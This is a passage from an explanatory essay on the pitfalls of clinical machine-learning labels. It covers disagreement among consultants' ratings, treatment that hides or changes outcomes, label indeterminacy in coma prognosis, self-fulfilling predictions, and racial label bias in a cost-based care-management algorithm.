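If the doctors actually agree on 84% of patients, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.50, which is half of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two raters.

Researchers often attach words such as "fair" or "substantial" to ranges of kappa. The best-known scheme dates from the 1970s, and its inventors called the divisions "clearly arbitrary", as Cabitza and colleagues note. They also quote the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, who advised relying only on variables with a reliability above 0.8, a level that medical data seldom reach. He thought even that was a fairly low standard for medicine.

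### Eleven consultants and sixty cases

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, studied how disagreement between doctors' labels affects the models trained on them. They randomly selected 60 of about 80,000 hourly snapshots from the records of an intensive care unit in Glasgow. Each contained six numbers: the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline (drugs that support the circulation), the concentration of oxygen the patient was breathing, the oxygen level in the blood, average blood pressure and heart rate. Eleven consultants (senior specialists) each labelled all 60 independently, answering the question "How ill is the patient?" with a grade from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable).

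The scale combines the patient's condition with the treatment supporting it. Sylolypavan and colleagues define grade C patients as either more stable than those in D, or no more stable but needing less support from drugs, fluids or oxygen. Each consultant therefore had to decide how to weigh a normal blood pressure against the drugs maintaining it.

The consultants used the scale in very different ways. One gave grade C to 2 of the 60 snapshots and E to 6, while another gave C to 22 and E to 1. Fleiss' kappa on the Glasgow data was 0.383.

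The researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's labels. They used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and other algorithms gave comparable results. The models' F1 scores for reproducing their own consultant's labels ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. Judging by the models, one consultant seemed to rely most on the noradrenaline dose when assigning grade A, and another on the oxygen concentration.

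Next, the researchers ran all eleven models on 2,600 snapshots from an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. Half came from the last hour before a patient left the unit alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there. Given identical data, the models often gave different grades.

| Bern snapshots | Average Cohen's kappa between pairs of models | Fleiss' kappa across all eleven |
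|---|---|---|
| All 2,600 | 0.255 (range −0.01 to 0.48) | 0.236 |
| Patient about to leave alive | 0.21 | 0.174 |
| Patient about to die | 0.28 | 0.267 |

If two hospitals had each hired a different one of these consultants to label their data, their models would have differed noticeably. The consultants agreed somewhat more about dying patients than about those ready to leave.

These figures measure the consultants' disagreement only roughly. Each model learned from only 60 cases, and two models trained on different cases from the same consultant might also have disagreed. The researchers plan to use repeated cases to find out how often a consultant contradicts himself. The consultants were also judging six numbers without a patient in front of them, so they couldn't use most of what they might have noticed at the bedside.

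The researchers also compared the models' labels with the patients' outcomes, counting A as correct for patients who left alive and E as correct for those who died. The first consultant's model gave an A to 337 of the 1,300 who left alive and an E to 229 of the 1,300 who died. A model trained on the majority vote of all eleven consultants had an F1 score of 0.254. When the researchers included only consultants whose own models reproduced their labels with a score above 0.7, the F1 score rose to 0.438, higher than almost every individual consultant's model. They recommend checking how well a model can learn each expert's labels before combining them.

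That recommendation rests on a peculiar test. Every B, C or D counted as an error, so tossing a coin between A and E would have been right half the time and would have beaten both votes. The consultants had been grading how ill patients were, not predicting who would leave or die within the hour, and many patients merit an E on arrival without dying in the next hour. When the researchers later combined five hours of predictions and gave credit for less extreme grades, the selective vote was only slightly better than the full one. The correlation between how learnable a consultant's labels were and how well the model predicted outcomes was 0.51 in the original test but −0.51 in the later one. Labels may be learnable simply because the consultant follows a simple rule, which could be a poor one.

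Sylolypavan and colleagues also doubt that a hospital can always settle disputes by deferring to a "super expert". They couldn't test this directly, because the data were anonymous and they didn't know which consultants were most senior.

### How far averaging helps

Developers usually respond to disagreement by collecting more opinions and averaging them. This works well if raters make independent random errors. The average of nine ratings then has a third of the random error of a single rating. Developers can measure the disagreement with kappa and collect ratings until the average is stable.

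Some disagreement also has a removable cause, such as missing context or ambiguous wording. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Only 2.4% of the variation in marks came from some physicians being consistently stricter than others, so replacing the strict ones would barely reduce disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain but the information was adequate.

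This suggests that a labelling team should give its raters more information about each patient before it hires more raters. But these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest is unexplained. Nearly all the cases had just two raters, and the physicians were marking text rather than assessing patients.

Averaging can't correct an error that all the raters share, and it can hide a difference in standards. For carpal tunnel syndrome, a compressed nerve in the wrist, Cabitza and colleagues note that orthopaedic surgeons may diagnose from a physical examination alone, while neurologists use an electrical test of the nerve. Pooling their labels would average two definitions of the condition. Cabitza and colleagues also question accepting a diagnosis when, say, nine out of twelve experts agree on it. The other three may be wrong, or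 they may have noticed something the nine missed.

### Four problems with different remedies

People who call clinical judgement impossible to capture may mean that it is unspoken, unrecorded, unknowable or disputed because people's values differ. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

| Condition | Example | What would help | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspoken: the clinician knows but can't explain | A nurse can tell that a patient looks worse but can't say how | Asking for a rating or a comparison between patients | Asking her to write down her rule |
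| Unrecorded: someone noticed, but the data don't show it | The young man braced himself against the wall | A new field in the record, a camera, or a question at the time | A better algorithm run on the old data |
| Unknowable: nobody can ever observe the answer | Whether a patient would have woken from a coma if doctors had not withdrawn life support | Estimates that state their uncertainty | More raters, if the aim is to find the true answer |
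| Disputed on values: people agree on the facts but rank them differently | Whether a patient who walks in pain is doing better than one who is comfortable in bed | Asking the patient, or deciding openly whose priorities count | Averaging the opinions of more doctors |

Raters can disagree in any of the four, so a hospital can't tell from a low kappa which one it is facing. Shen and colleagues warn that when the outcome can't be observed, experts may disagree because the answer is truly uncertain rather than because some rated carelessly.

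One patient can present all four. Suppose a nurse believes that patient C, who has stopped coming to the clinic, should get one of the five places. Something in C's voice on the telephone worries her, and the hospital can capture that worry by asking her for a rating. She also knows that C's daughter has moved away, which the hospital could record if it added a question about help at home. Nobody can observe how C fares both with the weekly calls and without them. And if C is the sickest patient but G would benefit more from the calls, the hospital can't decide which of them to enrol by collecting more ratings.

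## Outcomes that treatment hides or changes

Let Y be 1 if C has an emergency admission within a year and 0 if not. Y(calls) is the value Y would take if C got the weekly calls, and Y(no calls) is the value if C didn't. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. If C gets a place, the record will contain Y(calls). Y(no calls) is then a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened under a treatment the patient did not receive.

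Clinicians making a decision usually want to know a potential outcome. A nurse choosing whom to call needs to know how each patient would do without the calls, and how much the calls would help. But a model trained on ordinary records predicts how patients do under the care they get. In symbols, the nurse wants P(Y(no calls) = 1 | X = x), while the model estimates P(Y = 1 | X = x). These probabilities are equal if nobody in the training data got calls or if calls make no difference, but otherwise they can differ greatly.

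In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) calls this kind of mismatch target specification bias. He argues that decision-makers define their target for an imagined situation in which all patients get the same care. But the labels come from real hospitals, where patients' age, medical history, wealth and wishes affect their care, so even error-free labels can describe the wrong situation.

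### The pneumonia model and asthma

Tal's main example is a mid-1990s project that *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes in detail. Its researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Their most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

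The team also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 11% of all pneumonia patients die under usual care. Among those with asthma, 5% die when they go to intensive care, but 20% would die if they stayed at home. A model trained on the records will learn the 5% figure and rate asthma patients as safer than average. If a doctor trusts the model and sends 100 of them home, 20 will die instead of 5.

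The researchers could have repaired the neural network, for example by retraining it without asthma patients, but they decided against using it because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually intensive care, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective, and nobody would have noticed. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but it had a visible weight for asthma, which they could change to zero or to a positive number. Hardly any of the asthma patients had gone without intensive treatment, so the researchers could not estimate the right number from the data and had to rely on medical knowledge.

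Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients in the same project, of whom 1,542 had died. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same explanation for all three, since people with these conditions may get care sooner and more of it.

Whether such a model is wrong depends on its use. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) called the unrepaired model correct for an insurer. An insurer wants to know how many customers will die given the care that hospitals provide, and a model can learn this from the records. A doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know the patient's risk without it.

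Tal distinguishes this problem from using a proxy such as cost, which differs in kind from need. In the pneumonia data, the label was death, which was the outcome the doctors cared about. The deaths were counted correctly, so better labels would not have helped. More patients from the same hospitals would not have helped either, because those hospitals would have kept sending people with asthma to intensive care.

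Tal compares the problem to timekeeping. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory has. Physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from this ideal, partly by varying the density of the atoms and calculating what the clock would do at zero density. He would like developers to report a model's accuracy in the same way, against the target that decision-makers have in mind and with a margin for uncertainty. But a hospital can't vary care as freely as a physicist varies density, since measuring directly how people with asthma do at home would require sending them home.

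"The same care for everyone" is also too vague to be a target. Asthma might look only slightly dangerous if every patient went to intensive care, but very dangerous if they all stayed at home. Tal accepts that doctors may want several predictions, one for each treatment they are considering. Developers therefore have to name the treatment. For the pneumonia project, it would have been care at home, since the doctors wanted to know which patients could safely stay out of hospital.

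### When a decision hides the outcome

Treatment changed what happened to the asthma patients, but the records still showed whether each one lived or died. Some decisions leave no usable outcome. If a doctor sends a patient with chest pain home without a heart test, the hospital never learns what the test would have found. Researchers use the term "selective labels" when the data contain outcomes only for people who received a certain decision. The term comes from work on bail, where, as Liu and colleagues explain, nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have turned up for trial.

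D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. The company knew whether the people its loan officers accepted had repaid, so he could check the model's recommendations to refuse some of them, but not its recommendations to accept people the officers had refused. Similarly, a hospital can check a model's recommendations to skip tests that its doctors ordered, but not recommendations to order tests that they skipped.

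Without further assumptions, the hospital can only give a range. If the model recommends testing 50 patients whom the doctors sent home, anywhere from none to all of them might have tested positive. To get a single figure, researchers usually assume that, among patients who look alike in the record, the decision to test was unrelated to what the test would have shown, and that every kind of patient had some chance of being tested. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also relies on both assumptions for its exact estimates.

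Doctors' judgement makes both assumptions doubtful. If doctors order a test for patients who look grey and sweaty but don't record those signs, the tested patients will be sicker than untested patients with identical charts. And if doctors always make the same choice for some kind of patient, the data have no outcomes for the alternative. A model can then only extrapolate from other patients, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that this may give the wrong answer.

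### A hundred patients in a coma

After a cardiac arrest, doctors may restart a patient's heart but not know whether the patient will wake up. Waking can take days. If the doctors think the patient has no chance of waking, families usually agree to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. A model that predicted recovery under continued treatment could help with this decision, but patients whose treatment stopped have no label because no one can observe whether they would have recovered.

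Suppose 100 patients are comatose. Doctors withdraw treatment from 60 of them, and 25 of the other 40 recover. Developers have several options for estimating how often such patients would recover with continued treatment.

- They can count all 60 withdrawals as failures. The recovery rate is then 25/100, or 25%. This assumes that the doctors were right every time.
- They can drop the 60 from the data. The rate is then 25/40, or 62.5%. Applying this figure to all 100 patients assumes that 37 or 38 of the 60 would have recovered, although doctors had picked them out as the worst cases.
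- They can ask experts to estimate each patient's chance. If the experts say 5% for each of the 60, that adds 3 expected recoveries, and the rate is 28/100, or 28%.

From the data alone, the rate could be anywhere from 25% (if none of the 60 would have recovered) to 85% (if all of them would have). The experts' answer is near the bottom of this range. It may well be the best of the three, but that depends on whether the experts are right, which the 100 records can't show.

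This is an example of label indeterminacy, where a patient's true label can never be known. A patient who missed a heart test might still come back for one, but no later examination can show whether a patient who has died would have woken up. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, who introduced the term, add in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) that developers have no principled way to choose among the possible substitutes for the true label. A developer doesn't need the truth about each past patient if some method gives reliable predictions for new ones, but every available method depends on an assumption that nobody can check or that is known to be false.

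### Ten methods with the same score

Schoeffer and colleagues used the records of 2,676 patients from one American medical centre to test how much the choice matters. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 1,650 of them (61.7%). For most of these 1,650, the researchers had estimates from a panel of 38 leading specialists from several countries. The specialists met online in groups of at least three, heard a structured summary of each case, asked questions, and then separately rated the patient's chance of recovery had treatment continued. The seven possible ratings ran from "no chance" to "more likely than not".

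The researchers trained ten models that differed only in how they handled the patients whose treatment had stopped. They tested all ten on patients with known outcomes. The AUROCs ranged from 0.921 to 0.927, so this test gave no reason to prefer one model over another.

The models made very different predictions for the patients whose treatment was withdrawn. Doctors often consider stopping treatment when the chance of recovery is below 1%. For seven of the models, the table shows the share of these patients whose predicted chance of recovery was below that threshold. The share for each of the other three models was within about one percentage point of the share for a similar model in the table.

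| How the developers handled withdrawn patients | Share who would stay withdrawn |
|---|---|
| Assumed that none would have recovered | 52.0% |
| Used only those whom every expert put at 1% or less | 43.9% |
| Dropped them | 30.1% |
| Copied the outcome of the most similar patient with a known outcome | 23.4% |
| Used only those whom the experts all put on the same side of 1% | 10.9% |
| Used the experts' average | 6.9% |
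| Used the most optimistic expert | 0.6% |

For 323 patients, 19.6% of those whose treatment was withdrawn, at least one model predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%. The models also ranked patients differently, so the developers couldn't reconcile them by raising or lowering all of one model's scores. One patient had a chance of over 70% according to the model based on the most optimistic expert, but under 5% according to the model that copied outcomes from similar patients. For another patient, the second of these models gave the higher chance.

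The exact percentages depend partly on how the researchers converted ratings into numbers. They gave each rating the top value of its range, so "very small chance", meaning 1% to 5%, counted as 5%. With three experts, one such rating was enough to raise a patient's average above 1%. But rounding up can't explain the gap between the two methods at the top of the table and the method that drops the withdrawn patients, or the reversals in order.

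### Training on what might have happened

Shen and colleagues took up the same problem in August 2026. Their paper shares one author with the earlier study and uses ratings from the same expert panel, but divides the patients differently. All 2,497 adults in the study had been comatose after a cardiac arrest between 2010 and 2022. The researchers called 1,068 cases certain, because hospital staff had seen how the patient did under continued treatment. Of these patients, 726 recovered and 342 did not. They called the other 1,429 cases uncertain. Doctors had withdrawn treatment in 867 of them, and in the other 562 the patient had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest before anyone could see whether the brain would recover.

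Three to five experts had rated each uncertain case. The researchers converted each rating into a probability, again using the top of its range, and averaged the results. If three experts chose ratings ending at 1%, 5% and 25%, the patient's target was 10.3%.

They then trained neural networks to minimise a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are, with one part for each kind of case:

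L = L_certain + λ × L_align

L_certain compares predictions with known outcomes, using a standard penalty that grows steeply as wrong predictions become more confident. For a predicted probability of recovery of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 if the patient recovers and 2.30 if the patient doesn't. The researchers could also multiply the penalty for patients who did not recover by a weight, ω, so that errors on those patients count more in training.

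L_align is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the average of the experts' estimates for the uncertain cases. If the model predicts 0.40 for the patient whom the experts put at 0.103, the squared difference for that patient is (0.40 − 0.103)², or about 0.09. The number λ sets how much L_align counts, and when λ is zero, the experts' estimates don't affect the model.

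The researchers trained 42 networks with different values of ω and λ, along with other types of model. They tested each model on patients left out of its training, using AUROC and the Brier score for the certain cases. For the uncertain cases, they measured the average distance between the model's prediction and the experts' estimate. The table shows five of the models. XGBoost is a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

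| Model | AUROC, certain cases | Brier score, certain cases | Distance from experts, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, certain cases only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| XGBoost, with experts' averages | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Neural network, certain cases only (ω = 1, λ = 0) | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Neural network, moderate alignment (ω = 8, λ = 0.5) | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural network, strong alignment (ω = 32, λ = 4) | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

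The AUROC barely differs between the three neural networks, so a developer couldn't tell them apart by that measure alone. The network trained only on certain cases was off from the experts by 41 percentage points on average, while the most strongly aligned network was off by only 5. As the predictions for uncertain cases moved towards the experts' estimates, the Brier score for the certain cases got worse.

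The strongly aligned network's Brier score for the certain patients was much worse, at 0.407. About 68% of these patients recovered, so predicting 68% for every one of them would have scored about 0.22. Even the moderately aligned network did slightly worse than that. Both networks still ranked patients well, but their probabilities were much too low for patients who kept their treatment. Strong alignment also lowered the predictions for 225 uncertain patients to whom every expert had given more than a 1% chance of recovery.

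Shen and colleagues say that developers should choose a point on this trade-off openly, based on the harm each kind of error does. A doctor can't avoid the choice by using one model for patients whose outcomes are certain and another for patients whose outcomes are uncertain. When the doctor needs the prediction, nobody has decided whether to withdraw treatment, so the patient doesn't yet belong to either group.

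The trade-off probably arises because patients with similar model inputs ended up in different groups. The inputs were only a few early facts, such as age, first heart rhythm and response to pain. Some of these similar patients stayed on treatment and often recovered, while others had it stopped and got low estimates from the experts. The doctors and experts may have seen signs of brain damage that the inputs didn't include, or they may have been too pessimistic about the patients whose treatment stopped.

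### Whether the experts share the doctors' pessimism

If the experts are as pessimistic as the doctors who withdrew treatment, training on their estimates will make the doctors' mistakes look scientific. The experts may well be that pessimistic, because they learned in hospitals where doctors routinely stop treating patients with certain signs, and so have rarely seen what happens to such patients when treatment continues. They also knew that the patients they were rating had died.

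The experts did not automatically endorse the original withdrawal decisions. In 911 of the 1,429 uncertain cases (64%), at least one expert put the chance of recovery above 1%, and in 225 of those, all the experts did. However, the 911 include patients who died of other causes, and 1% is a low threshold. An expert who estimates 3% when the true chance is 20% exceeds it but is still far too pessimistic.

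In the example of 100 patients, a true chance of 20% for each of the 60 would add 12 recoveries instead of 3, making the overall rate 37% instead of 28%. No one could detect the error from the records. Shen and colleagues checked whether their results changed when they converted the ratings to the middle or bottom of each range, and the comparison between models still held. That check addresses rounding, but it would not detect pessimism that all the experts shared.

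Agreement with the experts is a weak safeguard, as a result in the paper's appendix shows. The researchers also trained XGBoost on the most pessimistic labels possible, which assume that no uncertain patient would have recovered. This version's predictions were closer to the experts' estimates than those of the version trained on the estimates themselves, with an average distance of 0.140 compared with 0.164. Two other types of model showed the same pattern.

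This is probably because the certain cases, most of whom recovered, raise every prediction, and labels of zero offset this more than labels of a few per cent do. Whatever the cause, a developer who chose between these two models by their distance from the experts would pick the one trained as if every withdrawal were correct. A short distance therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the experts' distinctions between patients, let alone that it has corrected the doctors' pessimism.

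Relying only on cases where experts agree has the same weakness. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a method that combines observed outcomes with experts' consistent decisions, using simulations with different assumptions about the biases experts share. The method did better than the alternatives except in what its developers call its failure mode. Experts can agree because they all know something or because they all make the same mistake, and their agreement looks the same in both cases. Using the most optimistic expert assumes the opposite error, which the data can't confirm either.

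The objection therefore holds against anyone who treats the estimates as the truth, which Shen and colleagues explicitly don't. It is weaker against the narrower claim that asking experts is better than silently assuming 0% or dropping the patients. Others can at least dispute an explicit estimate, and developers can retrain the model with higher estimates to see which patients' predictions change. The panel could also estimate recovery for patients whose treatment continued, without knowing their outcomes. Underestimating their recovery would be evidence of pessimism, although accurate estimates would not prove that the panel was right about patients with worse signs.

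Patients whose treatment continued despite a poor forecast would be more informative still. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that large datasets might make it possible to identify them. It also suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, which is less promising here. If each of the 60 withdrawals counted as half a failure, the recovery rate would be 25/70, or about 36%. That figure lies between the rates obtained by counting the withdrawals in full and by dropping them, but there is no particular reason to think it is right.

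### Predictions that make themselves come true

Suppose a hospital trains its model on the assumption that every decision to withdraw treatment was correct, then uses the model to make those decisions. The model gives a patient a near-zero chance of recovery, the doctors stop treatment, and the patient dies. The hospital records a correct prediction and adds it to the data for the next model.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates predictions that change the outcome from predictions that change only how it comes about. In the first case, a patient who would have woken up dies because of the prediction. In the second, a patient who would have died within the week anyway dies a few days sooner. The records of the two deaths may look identical, so doctors can't tell from them which patients they were wrong about.

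A prediction can also cause harm when the model was accurate to begin with and no outcome was hidden. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. To spare patients the side effects when treatment isn't worthwhile, a medical centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and offers radiotherapy only to patients with better forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has taken it away from the patients it helped most.

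As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. While everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group survive for six months. The model correctly predicts 70% and 50%, and its AUROC is 0.60. The centre then stops treating the fast group, and only 30 of them survive. There are 20 more deaths, but the AUROC rises to 0.70 because survival now differs more between the two groups. A manager who checked only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

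If doctors use a model to find people at high risk of a heart attack and give them a drug that works, some of the predicted heart attacks won't occur. The heart attack rate in the high-risk group then moves closer to everyone else's, and the AUROC falls because the model helped prevent heart attacks. A hospital that withdrew the model for poor performance would harm its patients.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUROC means in a simple setting where the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same.

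| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Whom it treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a bad forecast | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a bad forecast | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example is in the top row and the heart drug is in the bottom one. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so the table can't be used as a general test. But it does show that a high AUROC after a model goes into use doesn't prove the model is safe. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, the researchers found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

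In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would have revealed a problem, because the model predicted 50% survival for the fast group and only 30% survived. But calibration would also have worsened if the model had helped patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a well-calibrated model stays well calibrated after it goes into use only if it changes no one's treatment, or changes it only where treatment makes no difference. Good calibration both before and after therefore means that the model had no effect on outcomes. If the centre responded by updating the forecast for the fast group to 30%, the model would be well calibrated again, but the same patients would still not get a treatment that works.

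Such a rule can also outlast the facts that justified it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted survival is below 10%. People with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant fall below this threshold. If ECMO later improves enough to save many of them, the hospital's data won't show the improvement, because none of these patients will have received ECMO.

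Van Amsterdam and colleagues propose testing whether a model helps by randomly giving some clinicians access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients. They also propose that developers predict the outcome under each treatment, which requires data from trials or a good record of why patients got the treatment they did.

The hospital with five places also needs that record. Suppose C gets the weekly calls, starts coming to the clinic again and has no emergency admissions all year. If the hospital retrains its model on that year's data without including who got calls, the model will predict that patients like C do well, and C may lose the place even though the calls prevented admissions.

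## Proxy outcomes and the errors they cause

In the invented hospital's table, a model that predicted cost perfectly would miss patients C, F and G, who were all very ill but got less care than they needed. To see why, suppose cost equals need times access, where access is the share of needed care that a patient gets. One woman has a need of 10 but an access of 0.6, because she can't easily take time off work, so her cost is 6. A man has a need of 7 and full access, so his cost is 7. A model that predicts cost without error will rank him above her. With her access, her need would have to be almost 12 for her cost to equal his.

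Now suppose the hospital offers a place to anyone with a predicted cost of 6 or more. Under this single cost threshold, people with full access qualify once their need reaches 6, while people with an access of 0.6 qualify only once their need reaches 10.

### Random error and label bias

Wrong labels don't always have this effect. Suppose instead that each year every patient has an even chance, at random, of getting all the care they need or only 60% of it. Many individual costs will be misleading, but a model learns averages, and patients with any given need will get 80% of the care they need on average. If the inputs show how ill each patient is, the model will predict a cost of 8 for the woman and 5.6 for the man, which puts them in the right order. Developers can overcome this kind of noise by training on more patients.

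More patients won't help if the same people lack access every year. Label bias is a gap between proxy and construct that differs systematically between groups of patients. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, give a formal definition. As before, let Y* be the construct (need) and Y the proxy (cost). Let A be the patient's group, and let R be the best possible prediction of Y from the patient's inputs and group. Then Y is a biased proxy if, for two groups a and b,

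E[Y* | R = r, A = a] ≠ E[Y* | R = r, A = b]

where E means the average. In words, patients from the two groups who have the same score differ in their average need. In the example, patients with a score of 6 have a need of 6 if they have full access and 10 if they don't. Because the definition assumes the best possible prediction, a badly built model can't be the explanation.

The groups don't have to be racial. They could be people who live near the hospital and people who live far away.

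Checking the definition requires some measure of Y*, which by assumption nobody has recorded. Mhasawade and colleagues instead use a second proxy that they are willing to treat as unbiased, such as the number of chronic illnesses. They leave open how to recognise a biased proxy when no unbiased one is available. The second proxy also needs to be fairly precise. In their simulations, a noisier proxy made the gap between groups look smaller, so a rough measure of need can make a biased model look less biased than it is.

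### Equal costs, unequal illness

The best-known case of label bias involves a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for care management, which offers extra nursing attention and appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) with access to its inputs, scores and label, which outsiders rarely get to see.

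The researchers studied insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The program used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical cost for the following year. The health system automatically put patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost forward for care management. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the patients would benefit from it.

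At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Test results also showed higher blood pressure, less well-controlled diabetes, and worse kidney disease and anaemia in Black patients than in White patients with the same score.

The program predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, so checking it against its own label would have revealed little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. Less of their spending went on inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

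Obermeyer and colleagues couldn't determine from these data why the costs differed. They suggest people with less money have more trouble with transport, time off work and childcare, even if insured. They also cite evidence that doctors perceive Black patients differently and that Black patients have less trust in the health system. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted significantly more preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. All of these factors would lower access in the formula above.

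The study's most quoted figure comes from a simulation. Of the patients above the 97th percentile, 17.7% were Black. The researchers swapped a White patient above this threshold with a Black patient below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. By then, 46.5% of the group above the threshold was Black.

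This figure doesn't show what a better model would achieve, because the swaps used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a real model would have to predict.

### The same data with other targets

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models to find out what a real model could achieve. The models differed only in what they were trained to predict. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. None used race. The table describes the highest-scoring 3% of patients under each model, in data kept out of training.

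| Learning target | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's avoidable costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but changed accuracy much less. Each model did best on its own target, but for all three, the 3% of patients selected accounted for far more than 3% of every outcome measured. A developer who compared only these accuracy figures could have defended any of the three targets.

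The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the count probably understates illness among people with poor access to care. If so, the true gap between Black and White patients at the same score was wider than one condition. The count also gives every condition the same weight, although a hospital might consider heart failure more important than an underactive thyroid.

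Even a perfect measure of illness would not necessarily identify the patients who would benefit most from the programme, which was the health system's aim. Benefit depends on counterfactual outcomes, the problem described in the previous section. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems avoid this problem by assuming that the patients in greatest need will benefit most.

### What the doctors did with the scores

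Primary care doctors reviewed patients above the 55th percentile, so the program did not make the final decision for most patients. The doctors saw information from each patient's records and claims, which gave them a chance to correct the program's mistakes. The researchers compared the patients who enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with groups of the same size chosen in other ways.

| How the places were filled | Black patients | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
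|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar original scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar original scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but this may overstate the correction. The patients the doctors enrolled included only slightly more Black people than a random draw of patients with the same scores would have, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test (P = 0.83). The enrolled patients were also no sicker than a random draw.

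However, this is weak evidence about how well doctors recognise need. Enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether the patient lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance was continuous. The doctors may have been looking for patients who would cooperate with the programme rather than the sickest. Still, the comparison shows that adding a clinician's review to a biased score won't necessarily remove the bias.

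### What has changed since 2019

The researchers then contacted the program's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build on this change in a later version of the program.

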